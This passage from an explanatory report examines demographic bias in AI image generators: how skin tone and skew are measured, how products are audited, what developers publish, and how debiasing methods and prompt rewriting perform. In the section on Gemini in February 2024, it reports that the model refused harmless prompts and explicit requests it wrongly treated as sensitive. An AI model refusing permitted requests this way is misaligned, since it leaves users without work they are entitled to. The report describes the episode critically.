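Some researchers measure skin tone rather than race, because race is a social category that studies define in different ways. They can measure color directly from the pixels without guessing a person's ancestry. Balestri's audit used three scales. The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to describe how mostly white patients reacted to the sun, so it distinguishes poorly among darker tones. The Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin better. PERLA has 11 tones, numbered from darkest to lightest, the reverse of the other two.

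Lighting is a major difficulty in measuring skin tone, because a warm lamp or a shadow can darken a face in a picture. Experiments cited in the audit found that lighting, cameras and backgrounds can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. The largest difference between the two models was about 1.6 steps, for the prompt "a person" (5.1 for Gemini and 3.5 for GPT), so uncorrected lighting could have produced much of it.

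Balestri therefore corrected each image before measuring it:

1. Software evened out the contrast and blended the result with the original image.
2. It estimated the color of the light from the brightest parts of the background, then adjusted the whole image. Using the background avoids treating warm-toned skin as a color error.
3. It selected the skin and left out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
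4. It grouped the skin pixels into four colors and averaged the most common ones, so that glare and deep shadows had less influence.
5. It matched the average to the nearest tone on each scale.

This can't remove makeup, and a background that isn't neutral in color could make the lighting correction inaccurate.

Skin tone also can't replace race entirely. A white person and an East Asian person may have the same skin tone, so a model that drew only white people with varied tans could look diverse on the Monk scale. Gemini's results for "a person" came close to this. It is better to report both skin tone and race.

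### How averages hide a skew

Auditors summarize thousands of labels in a few numbers. The simplest is the overall share of women, but it can look balanced even when occupations are completely divided by gender. If a model generates images of 100 engineers, all men, and 100 nurses, all women, the overall share is 50%.

Other summaries start with each occupation separately. Distance from parity is the number of percentage points between the share of women and 50%. Entropy measures how mixed the people are:

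entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. The table shows both measures and the stereotype score for some invented models, with distance and entropy averaged over the two jobs:

| What the model draws | Women overall | Distance from parity | Entropy | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All engineers men, all nurses women | 50% | 50 points | 0 | 100 |
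| All engineers women, all nurses men | 50% | 50 points | 0 | −100 |
| 75% of engineers men, 75% of nurses women | 50% | 25 points | 0.81 | 50 |
| Everyone a woman | 100% | 50 points | 0 | 0 |
| Both jobs evenly split | 50% | 0 points | 1 | 0 |

Distance and entropy both show that the jobs are skewed, but not in which direction. The stereotype score shows the direction, but it is the same for a model that draws only women as for one that is perfectly balanced. Similarly, DALL-E 3's single portraits scored +50 and −30 on the two sets of jobs, which averaged to 10.

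Entropy is also easy to misread because it changes slowly near an even split. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, and a 75/25 split still has 0.81, which makes the split look more balanced than it is. The share of women in each occupation is easier to understand, and readers can calculate the other measures from it.

All these summaries count people and leave out everything else in the picture. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) used a method that doesn't require labeling anyone. They took captions such as "A person playing an instrument", replaced "person" with "man" in one copy and "woman" in another, and generated all three images from the same starting noise. They then measured how closely the "person" image resembled each of the others.

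In all three versions of Stable Diffusion that the researchers tested, the "person" images were consistently more like the "man" images than the "woman" images. For one set of captions in version 1.4, CLIP's image encoder gave an average similarity of 0.808 to the "man" images and 0.794 to the "woman" images. The researchers also used software to identify objects in the images. Objects mentioned in the prompt appeared at similar rates for men and women, but the rates often differed for objects it didn't mention. For example, men and women might play different instruments when the prompt didn't specify one.

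The method avoids one source of error, but the similarity scores are hard to interpret. A difference of 0.014 doesn't translate into a percentage of men, and the software that compares the images may have biases of its own. The method is most useful alongside a count of people, since a model could draw equal numbers of male and female musicians but give the men and women different instruments.

### Auditing a product from outside

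With an open model, a researcher can record the exact version, prompt and settings, and someone else can repeat the test years later. Hosted products allow much less control, partly because they may rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model.

Newer products may do much more than reword a prompt. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about "a basic prompt" before producing the final image. The mode can also turn a request that breaks OpenAI's rules into an acceptable one instead of refusing it. If a system changed a request about race this way, an auditor might mistake the change for a failure to follow the prompt.

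Results may also depend on who is asking. According to OpenAI's 2025 addendum, personalization settings can affect the people its model draws by default. OpenAI also hopes to eventually adapt open prompts to the user's location. Auditors in Italy and Nigeria could then correctly report different defaults for the same product, and neither result would apply to all users.

The model itself can also change soon after an audit. Balestri tested the versions available on January 28, 2026. On February 26, Google announced a newer model (Raisinghani, *Nano Banana 2*, 2026), which replaced Nano Banana Pro as the default image generator in the Gemini app (Neowin, *Google launches Nano Banana 2*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* says that the new version began rolling out in ChatGPT on the day of the announcement. Someone who ran half an audit in the ChatGPT app before that day and half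 afterward could have tested two different models.

Those changes were public, but a company could also alter a rewriter's instructions without telling anyone or renaming the model. Repeating a fixed set of prompts every week would help outsiders notice such a change, though not identify its cause. At a minimum, auditors should record the date, the country, the account settings, any revised prompt the product returns and every request that produced no image.

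### What developers publish

Developers can avoid many of these problems because they can see the rewritten prompts and control the model version. OpenAI published fairly detailed results in March 2025, when it compared DALL-E 3 with the image generator in GPT-4o. These are its figures for open prompts about one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor":

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
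|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

The newer model's output was more varied on most measures, particularly race, but people with very dark skin made up 0% for both models. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or any margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are, such as 86% versus 79% men.

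The overall split of 79% men and 21% women hides how lopsided the results for individual prompts probably were. A single prompt with that split would have a gender entropy of 0.74, but the published figure is 0.27, which corresponds to a split of about 95/5. The lower figure would make sense if OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts that were each more lopsided than the total. The last part of the table supports this, since 54% of the prompts produced the same gender all 20 times.

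Counting mixed prompts is a generous measure, because one woman among 20 pictures is enough for a prompt to count as mixed. If a model drew women 5% of the time, about 64% of prompts would still qualify. Group prompts qualify even more easily, because 20 pictures of three people show 60 people. At the same 5% rate, about 95% of those prompts would include at least one woman. OpenAI reports that all its group prompts produced more than one gender. Women made up 44% of the people shown, so the mixture was real, but the 100% figure alone would not have shown this.

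OpenAI also tested whether the model adds variety where it doesn't belong, with prompts such as "The founding fathers". GPT-4o showed people with the expected attributes 97% of the time, and DALL-E 3 did so 92% of the time. None of these tests used prompts that state a person's demographic attributes. OpenAI says it expects the model to follow such prompts, but the addendum doesn't report how often it does.

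OpenAI's figure of 67% white and the 96.9% that Balestri found for the newer GPT Image 1.5 don't show whether OpenAI's models became more or less diverse, because the two tests used different methods. OpenAI's prompts included jobs and moods, while Balestri asked only for a person in general and sent the prompts directly to the model through a developer interface.

In 2025, OpenAI called entropy and the share of mixed prompts "key metrics" for future progress on gender. Neither metric appears in its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 or in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September. Both cards mainly cover images that break OpenAI's rules. In one test with prompts designed to produce such images, 1.09% of attempts with the main 2.5 model got an unsafe image past the safeguards, compared with 1.64% for 2.0. The results include a category for hate, but a model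 that drew every doctor as a man could still get a perfect score.

Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) also give no figures for the gender, race or age of the people in generated images. They report scores for which model's images people prefer, and the only diversity test they list concerns artistic style. For ethics and safety, they refer readers to the cards for the underlying Gemini models.

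According to both Google cards, the models occasionally confuse left and right. An auditor who asks for a doctor on the left and a patient on the right, then labels people by position, could mistake a swapped pair for a demographic error. Labelers should therefore identify the doctor by what the person is doing.

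## Can changing the data, the training or the sampling remove the skew?

Developers can try to correct a skew by balancing the training data, training a finished model further, steering it while it removes noise, or inspecting the finished image and trying again. For open prompts, the best of these methods come close to whatever mix of people the researchers chose. There is much less evidence on explicit requests, because researchers have tested the methods for unusual combinations mostly on objects and animals.

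### Balancing the data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP-type models to find out how much balanced data helps. They distinguished overall balance (how many pictures show men and how many show women) from associations, such as an occupation appearing more often with men. Their algorithm weights each image-caption pair and uses the weights to decide which pairs to drop. After it removed about 10% of the data, gender was balanced overall and no longer correlated with occupation.

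A model's overall balance depended mostly on the data it was trained on last, so using balanced data for only the final 10% of training had a strong effect. Its associations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A developer could therefore fix a general tendency to favor men with fairly little training on balanced data, but would need much more to weaken the link between men and engineering.

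Even training a model entirely on balanced data left most of the link between gender and occupation in place. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed a model trained on 10 billion examples a random photograph of a man and one of a woman, and had it choose which person had a certain occupation. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced the gap between the genders from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one collection of faces, which means the model went from choosing one gender about 69% of the time to about 65%. On photographs of everyday scenes, the gap fell from 28.4 to 20.5 points. The researchers conclude that balancing is worthwhile but insufficient.

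One possible reason is that associations can return indirectly. A model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers also tried balancing related words such as "computer" and "briefcase". This improved the overall balance but left occupations more skewed than balancing them alone did, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once. The 10-billion-example test included these extra words, so a version without them might have done somewhat better.

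Balancing didn't noticeably reduce the models' ability to tell men from women, which a generator would need to follow a request for either. The study is good evidence that learned associations are hard to remove, but because these models match pictures with captions and don't generate images, it is weaker evidence of how much a generator's defaults would change.

Balancing each attribute separately can also leave some combinations scarce. In 1,000 pictures of doctors, half the doctors can be women and half can be Black, even if all 500 Black doctors are men. Pictures of two people have many more combinations. Two genders and seven race labels make 14 kinds of person. If the people on the left and right can each be any of the 14, and either can be the doctor, there are 14 × 14 × 2 = 392 arrangements, or 196 if left and right don't matter.

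If the rarest of the 392 arrangements appears in ten pictures, discarding pictures until every arrangement is equally common would leave only 3,920. Those arrangements cover only one pair of roles and don't account for differences in age. Repeating the rare pictures instead of discarding common ones would keep the dataset large, but the model might memorize the repeated pictures.

A generator may not need examples of every arrangement, though. The small models that Chang and colleagues trained could draw new pairs of icons once each icon had appeared in both positions. If the same held for people, a developer would need only 28 cases, one for each of the 14 kinds of person in each of the two roles. Better data could help with explicit requests as well as defaults, but nobody seems to have shown this with photographs of people.

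Developers can also keep the pictures and rewrite the captions, for example to mention gender consistently and to say who is treating whom. This may help with both defaults and roles, but it is untested for pictures of people.

### Training a finished model toward a chosen mix

Training a generator from scratch is expensive, so many researchers adjust a finished one, which is called fine-tuning. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5:

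1. The model draws a batch of pictures for an open prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a nurse, a person".
2. A classifier estimates the gender or race of each face.
3. Software works out which faces to change so that the batch matches the target with as little change as possible. If nine of ten nurses are women and the target is half, it would usually choose the four women whom the classifier is closest to labeling as men.
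4. Training adjusts the model so that those pictures get the new label. It also penalizes unrealistic faces and unnecessary changes to the rest of the picture.

The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They measured bias as the average gap between the shares of any two groups, using two genders and four broad racial groups:

| Version of the model | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
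|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Highest possible score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A gender score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84/16, and 0.16 to about 58/42. The tuned model is closer to balanced than 58/42, because with 60 images per prompt, a model that drew men and women equally often would still score about 0.10 by chance.

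The table also shows that tuning for some attributes can shift others that the developer leaves out. Tuning for race alone made the gender skew slightly worse. Tuning for both gender and race made the generated people younger, with the share aged about 40 or older falling from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a target of 25% for this group brought its share to 24.8% and kept gender and race balanced, so the method can control several attributes at once.

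The correction was much weaker for prompts that didn't follow the training template. On 40 prompts from a web dataset, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the gender score was 0.32, and the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. People rarely write prompts from a template, so these results are probably a better guide to everyday use.

The method also improved pictures of two people, reducing the race score from 0.45 to 0.15. But the prompts gave both people the same occupation, so this doesn't show whether a model asked for a CEO and an assistant would still make the CEO a man and the assistant a woman. The training also doesn't teach a model to follow explicit requests, because it rewards the right mix of people across a batch rather than the right person in a particular picture.

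Training against a classifier also risks teaching the model to fool it. When Shen and colleagues tuned the part of Stable Diffusion that removes noise, some faces looked like one gender to people while the classifier labeled them as the other, and skin texture got worse. The researchers recommend tuning the text encoder or the prompt instead. Learning just five artificial "words" to put before every prompt reduced the gender score to 0.24, almost as low as tuning the text encoder for gender did.

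Concept editing, a more targeted approach, changes the weights that connect certain words to the picture. In the same comparison, one such method, Unified Concept Editing, reduced the gender score only from 0.67 to 0.59. Another method, debiasVL, removes the gender direction from the encoded prompt instead of changing the weights. It raised the score to 0.98, which means the images for nearly every occupation showed only one gender.

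The researchers were comparing these methods with their own, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. But the debiasVL result makes sense, because the generator still has to draw somebody after the prompt loses its association with men or women, and it may draw the same kind of person every time.

### Steering open prompts

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives this as an argument for methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene during image generation. Most of these methods still need access to the model's internal calculations, so they are more useful to developers than to someone typing prompts into a commercial app.

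An early version was *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), which checks the user's prompt for listed occupations, such as "firefighter". When it finds one, it chooses a gender at random and adds a second kind of guidance that pushes the picture toward that gender and away from the other, without changing the prompt. Across 150 occupations, this moved Stable Diffusion 1.5's typical share of women toward the 46–54% range that the researchers counted as fair.

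A developer can choose other proportions by changing the odds of the random draw. Each draw is independent, so the method balances large sets of pictures but not necessarily small ones. At even odds, four pictures would all show the same gender one time in eight. Shen and colleagues point out that the method also can't correct occupations missing from the list.

Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, removed the need for a list. Their method works inside cross-attention, the link that passes the encoded prompt to the picture. Beforehand, the researchers compare pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute to find the direction in which, for example, "male" changes the signal. For an open prompt, the method then chooses a gender at random and applies

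new signal = old signal − its gender component + strength × direction of the chosen gender

Removing the old component matters because adding "female" to a signal that already suggests "male" can produce a face with mixed features. On four open models, the method reduced the average distance from equal shares by up to 87%, though the typical reduction may be smaller.

Before steering, the method checks how strongly the signal already indicates a gender. If the user asked for "a male nurse", it doesn't steer the image. This protects explicit requests that already work, but the method can't correct one that fails. When Qwen-Image draws a man for "a woman mover", a similar check might detect the word "woman" and leave the image unsteered. If the word had left only a faint signal, the method might instead treat the prompt as not specifying a gender and pick one at random.

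Pictures of two people could also be difficult. Gaintseva and colleagues add the same direction to every part of the picture, which would presumably push both people, such as a doctor and a patient, toward the same demographic group.

Other recent methods also target defaults:

- *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) finds groups of similar people without using labels, then uses them to reduce the gender skew for occupations.
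- *FairImagen* (2025) adjusts the encoded prompt for gender, race or both, but has to trade some fidelity for stronger corrections.
- *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) increased the variety of genders and races for several professions in FLUX, with 100 images for each profession before and after.
- *FairGen* (2025) can aim for any chosen mix, and explicitly leaves open which mix is fair.

### Steering toward rare combinations

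A separate group of methods starts with explicit requests that models fail to follow, such as "a hairy octopus". The simplest to explain comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*. It compares the request with a more ordinary version and amplifies the difference:

1. Remove the unusual word from the prompt, leaving "an octopus".
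2. At each step of denoising, estimate the noise three times, with the full prompt, the ordinary prompt and a blank prompt.
3. Combine the blank and full estimates in the usual way, with a guidance scale w.
4. Subtract the ordinary estimate from the full one, which isolates the effect of "hairy". Multiply this by a second scale, s, and add it:

final estimate = blank + w × (full − blank) + s × (full − ordinary)

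5. To keep the octopus in shape, extract an outline from a picture of an ordinary one and use it as a guide, except at the very beginning and end.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that one number measures how strongly an estimate pushes toward an octopus and another how strongly it pushes toward hair:

| Estimate | Octopus | Hair |
|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0 | 0 |
| "An octopus" | 1 | 0 |
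| "A hairy octopus" | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary guidance (w = 5) | 5 | 0.5 |
| With the extra term (w = 5, s = 5) | 5 | 1 |

The extra term doubles the push toward hair without changing the push toward an octopus, whereas raising ordinary guidance to 10 would double both. In the researchers' tests, setting the term's strength to s = 5 gave the best average results, while s = 9 turned the octopus into a blur.

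Two other methods were tested on the same benchmark, RareBench. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to check the unfinished picture at each step. If either the object or the unusual attribute is crowding out the other, it strengthens the weaker one and suppresses the stronger. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) mixes in the estimate for a related but more common prompt and recalculates the proportions at every step.

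RareBench has 40 prompts in each category, and an AI model scores the pictures out of 100. "Property" prompts give one object an unusual attribute, while "relation" prompts also require two objects to be arranged in a certain way:

| Method | Base model | Property, before and after | Relation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 80.0 → 93.0 | 74.0 → 76.5 |
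| Ni and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 77.5 → 97.5 | 58.8 → 63.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 | 49.4 → 96.9 | 51.2 → 65.6 |

All three methods are much better at adding an attribute than at arranging two objects. The first two teams got very different relation scores for the same unmodified model (74.0 and 58.8), so comparing the improvement within each row is safer than ranking the methods by their final scores.

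None of the benchmark's categories concerns race, gender or age, so extending these methods' results to people is an inference. It seems reasonable for a single person. The difference between "a woman mover" and "a mover" should isolate "woman" much as it does "hairy", provided that the model responds to the word. If it doesn't, the two estimates are identical, and multiplying their difference by five still gives zero.

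Alenichev's scene is harder. Comparing "a Black doctor treating a white child" with "a Black doctor treating a child" should isolate "white", but the formula doesn't tie that word to either person. If the model has already confused the two descriptions, the method could amplify the confusion and make the doctor white. The low relation scores are another reason for doubt, because the scene depends on who is treating whom.

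Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, tried to steer a video generator away from the scene it would otherwise produce. For the prompt "a snowy beach", for example, a language model suggests the more usual scene, "a tropical beach". At each step, the method estimates where that scene would lead and removes the part of the guidance that points that way. In tests with 400 prompts, the share of videos that defaulted to the usual scene dropped from 47% to 31%. None of the prompt categories concerned demographic attributes.

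This method depends on guessing the right alternative. When asked for a Black doctor and a white child, Midjourney mostly drew a Black doctor and a Black child. Someone who knew the usual stereotypes might guess a white doctor and a Black child instead, and the method would then push away from the wrong scene. In 12% of the failures Kang and Zwicker analyzed, the video fell back on a scene that the suggested alternative hadn't captured.

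A more common problem, which explained 29% of the analyzed failures, was that the method removed content the two scenes were supposed to share. This could also affect pictures of people, since the requested picture and the stereotypical one would have the same clinic, doctor and examination.

These methods slow generation, though not always by much. Kang and Zwicker's method needs three noise estimates per step instead of two. Ni and colleagues report that theirs increases the time per image from 7.36 to 9.34 seconds, or about 27%.

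### Checking the pictures and trying again

The last option is to let the generator finish, inspect the pictures and ask for new ones. Wan and Chang tested this with FairCritic, their correction method for pairs such as a CEO and an assistant. DALL-E 3 draws several pictures, and GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, checks them for bias. If it finds any, it writes suggestions, which the system adds to the instructions for the next round.

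One round of feedback reduced the stereotype score for occupations from 47.4 to 2.0. Women then made up about 53% of people in the female-stereotyped jobs, and men about 49% of those in the male-stereotyped jobs, so the low score doesn't come from drawing only women. For senior and junior roles, the score fell from 19.0 to 5.1, whereas a fixed instruction about fairness had pushed it past zero to −11.1.

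This is the strongest evidence here that a correction can work when two people have different roles. But it only concerns defaults, because the prompts never specified anyone's gender. The model is also old, and computing limits kept the researchers to one round of feedback, which still requires two sets of pictures and an inspection.

The same loop could check explicit requests. A critic would ask whether the doctor is Black and the child is white, and reject the picture if not. Whether this is practical depends on how often the generator gets it right. The table assumes a fairly good critic that approves 95% of correct pictures and wrongly approves 5% of the others:

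| Generator's success rate | Pictures needed for a 95% chance of one success | Share of approved pictures that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 95% |
| 10% | 29 | 68% |
| 1% | 299 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% |

Retrying would work well for a request like the plainly worded one for an interracial couple, which Sora got right half the time. It would be hopeless for a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, because generating so many pictures would be expensive and the critic makes mistakes. When nearly every picture is wrong, a critic that mistakenly approves even a small share of them will approve more wrong pictures than right ones.

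A critic that rewrites the prompt could do better than one that only rejects pictures, because a small change in wording can make a failing request succeed, as the word "blonde" did in Adobe Firefly.

The critic can also be biased. A model that associates doctors with white people might mistake a Black doctor for a nurse or a parent and reject a correct picture. BLIP's poor results on Wan and Chang's pairs show that accuracy on portraits isn't enough to rule this out. Before relying on a critic, a developer would need to test it on pictures of two people, including the unusual pairings it is supposed to approve.

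## What happens when developers rewrite prompts for diversity, and what mix of people is right?

Developers can also change a default by adding words to the prompt before it reaches the image model, leaving the model itself unchanged. OpenAI introduced this for DALL-E 2 in 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that applies when a prompt mentions a person but not their race or gender, as "firefighter" does. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the increase could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

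### Adding words to the prompt

OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but users soon figured out part of it. Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". The picture showed a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt, so it appeared on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes this and similar tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

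AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, built a similar layer and published its instructions. They placed GPT-4 between the user and SDXL:

1. GPT-4 checks whether the prompt mentions a profession.
2. It finds the person who practices that profession.
3. It checks whether the prompt mentions any country, nationality, race or ethnicity.
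4. It labels the person's gender as female, male or unknown.
5. If the race or gender is missing, the layer picks one at random, adds it to the prompt and passes the result to SDXL.

A developer might rewrite the prompt "a surgeon" as "an Indian female surgeon". Rewriting prompts this way greatly reduced SDXL's race and gender skews for professions, and it doesn't require retraining the image model.

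The result still depends on how well the model follows the added word. If the layer always adds either "woman" or "man",

share of women = P(adds "woman") × P(model follows "woman") + P(adds "man") × P(model ignores "man")

Suppose the layer asks for a woman in half of the prompts and a man in the other half. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested gender 98.4% of the time. At that rate, the share of women would be 0.5 × 0.984 + 0.5 × 0.016, or 50%. But Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture of "a woman mover", so the same layer would leave its movers entirely male.

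For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), pictures of people in an early trial mostly showed young white women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions. The company also tried adding a second language model to check and revise the prompts. On an internal score of how well the system followed OpenAI's guidelines, the best version got 77.1. OpenAI released a simpler version that got 64.0, not far above the original 60.8, partly because the extra step made the product slower. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but they suggest that the released rewriter missed many cases that OpenAI knew how to handle.

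Early versions also changed too much, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human. In another of OpenAI's examples, a woman plays the violin and a man plays the guitar. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect. A rewriter that adds a description of one person can therefore change the other as well.

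The cat and otter in OpenAI's current developer guide don't reveal whether its rewriter still adds race or gender to an unspecified person.

### Prompts that only look open

A fixed rule can treat race and gender as unspecified even when a prompt's context rules out most of the options. The prompt "a surgeon at the Battle of Waterloo" mentions a profession but no nationality, race or gender, so AlDahoul and colleagues' layer would presumably add a random race and gender. With six races and two genders at equal odds, only one picture in 12 would show a white man. The researchers designed the layer for pictures of present-day professions, where this problem seldom comes up, but a public chat product also receives requests for historical scenes.

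The rule also works poorly when a prompt includes two people. In "a surgeon operating on a white child", GPT-4 would find a racial description, so the layer would add no race for the surgeon, even though "white" describes only the child. Missing a description that is there is a worse mistake. If a rewriter doesn't recognize "red-haired and freckled" as a description of appearance, it may add "East Asian", which partly contradicts what the user asked for.

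### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to its Gemini chat app, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

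Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, and said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce that image.

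The two faults need different fixes. Gemini produced Black Vikings because it applied a correction meant for open prompts to prompts whose setting already implied what people should look like. Fixing this requires a system that recognizes context better. Gemini also refused explicit requests, which Google could in principle have fixed without changing how Gemini handled open prompts. To users, though, both faults looked like one policy against showing white people.

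Raghavan refers only to "tuning", so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from rewritten prompts and how much from changes to the model itself. Many accounts attribute the episode to prompt rewriting, which is plausible but goes further than Google's explanation.

The pause lasted about six months. In late August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would generate people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used it in English. Gemini still wouldn't generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or pictures of children. Later Gemini models draw people routinely, although the one that Balestri audited drew no Black people by default. There is no evidence that the 2024 episode caused this, but avoiding historical errors such as Black Vikings doesn't guarantee that a model will draw a varied mix of people by default.

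### The cost in historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much diversity instructions distort history. They had GPT-4o list historical events and the kinds of people who took part, then used Wikipedia passages to label which racial groups or genders were present. The benchmark has 756 entries, 600 of them about race. Two volunteers checked a sample of the race entries and judged about 92.5% of the labels correct.

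For each entry, the researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for a picture of the participants, with and without a diversity instruction. Software then sorted every face into one of seven racial groups. A picture scores a point for each group it correctly includes or leaves out. If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it gets five of the seven groups right, or 71%.

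| Instruction given to DALL-E 3 | Racial groups correctly included or left out | Groups shown beyond the historical number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Show people "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Anyone can have this role, whatever their race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The last column converts the researchers' percentages into numbers of groups. Even without a diversity instruction, DALL-E 3 showed an average of 1.3 more racial groups than it should have. Some of these may be classification errors, and OpenAI's own rewriting may have added others. The diversity instructions added roughly one more group. They affected Stable Diffusion 2 less, lowering its score from 63.7% to 60.8% and 58.6%.

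The paper's headline figure of a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity makes the effect sound larger than this. It matches the average of four increases for DALL-E 3, about 50% and 63% for race and over 300% for each of the two gender tests. The race results are a better guide. The gender increases are so large partly because divergence started low, and one row of gender results is identical for both image models on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

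Wan and colleagues also tested a fix in which a language model generates a description of who took part in the event, based on either its training data or Wikipedia passages, and adds it to the prompt. With Wikipedia, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than it had been with no diversity instruction. So rewriting prompts can make pictures more or less accurate, depending on whether the rewriter takes the setting into account. However, looking up facts for every prompt takes time, and most requests for a picture of a person have no historical setting.

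### Overshooting and undershooting

Even when a prompt has no historical setting, a developer can't be sure how much an instruction will change the output. Wan and Chang tested this on DALL-E 3 with pairs such as a manager and an assistant. They added a clause to the prompt saying that anyone could have either role "irrespective of their gender", without asking for female managers or male assistants.

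For senior and junior roles, the clause reduced the share of people matching the gender stereotype from about 59% to 44%, so DALL-E 3 now leaned toward showing women in charge and men assisting them. For the ten most stereotyped occupations, it reduced the share from 96% to 63%, which still left a clear stereotype.

The overshoot was small. The new split was closer to even than the old one, and if the test used the same 216 pictures as before, chance alone could account for almost five percentage points. The finding that the same wording had very different effects is more reliable. A rewriter that chooses each person's gender at random avoids some of this uncertainty because it sets the proportions directly, as long as the model follows its choices.

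### Who should appear when someone asks for a surgeon?

A developer who can control the mix still has to choose one. For "a surgeon", the main options give very different results:

| Target | Women among 100 surgeons |
|---|---|
| General surgeons in the United States, 2021 | About 23 |
| Consultant surgeons in England, early 2020s | About 15 |
| The world's population | About 50 |
| Equal shares | 50 |
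| Fellows of the Royal College of Surgeons of England in 1900 | 0 |

The American figure comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges, and the English ones from the Royal College of Surgeons, which admitted its first female fellow in 1911. Leaving the model's default alone wouldn't settle what share of surgeons should be women, since women made up from 16% to 83% of the surgeons Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt's wording.

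**Workforce statistics.** The best argument for matching the workforce is that the pictures then give viewers a roughly accurate idea of who does the job. A generator that made half of all surgeons women would poorly serve someone illustrating an article about the shortage of female surgeons. But it is hard to decide which workforce to match. Women are about 23% of American general surgeons but only about 6% of orthopedic surgeons. The share also depends on career stage, since a register of specialists includes people who trained decades ago. *Seeing Is Believing?* used trainees as a baseline, while Heer-Stavert used the specialist register. Both choices are reasonable, but they describe different generations of doctors. Matching the workforce also carries the effects of past exclusion into new pictures. If a generator matched the figures for American general surgeons, a user who kept the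 first picture would still get a man about 77% of the time.

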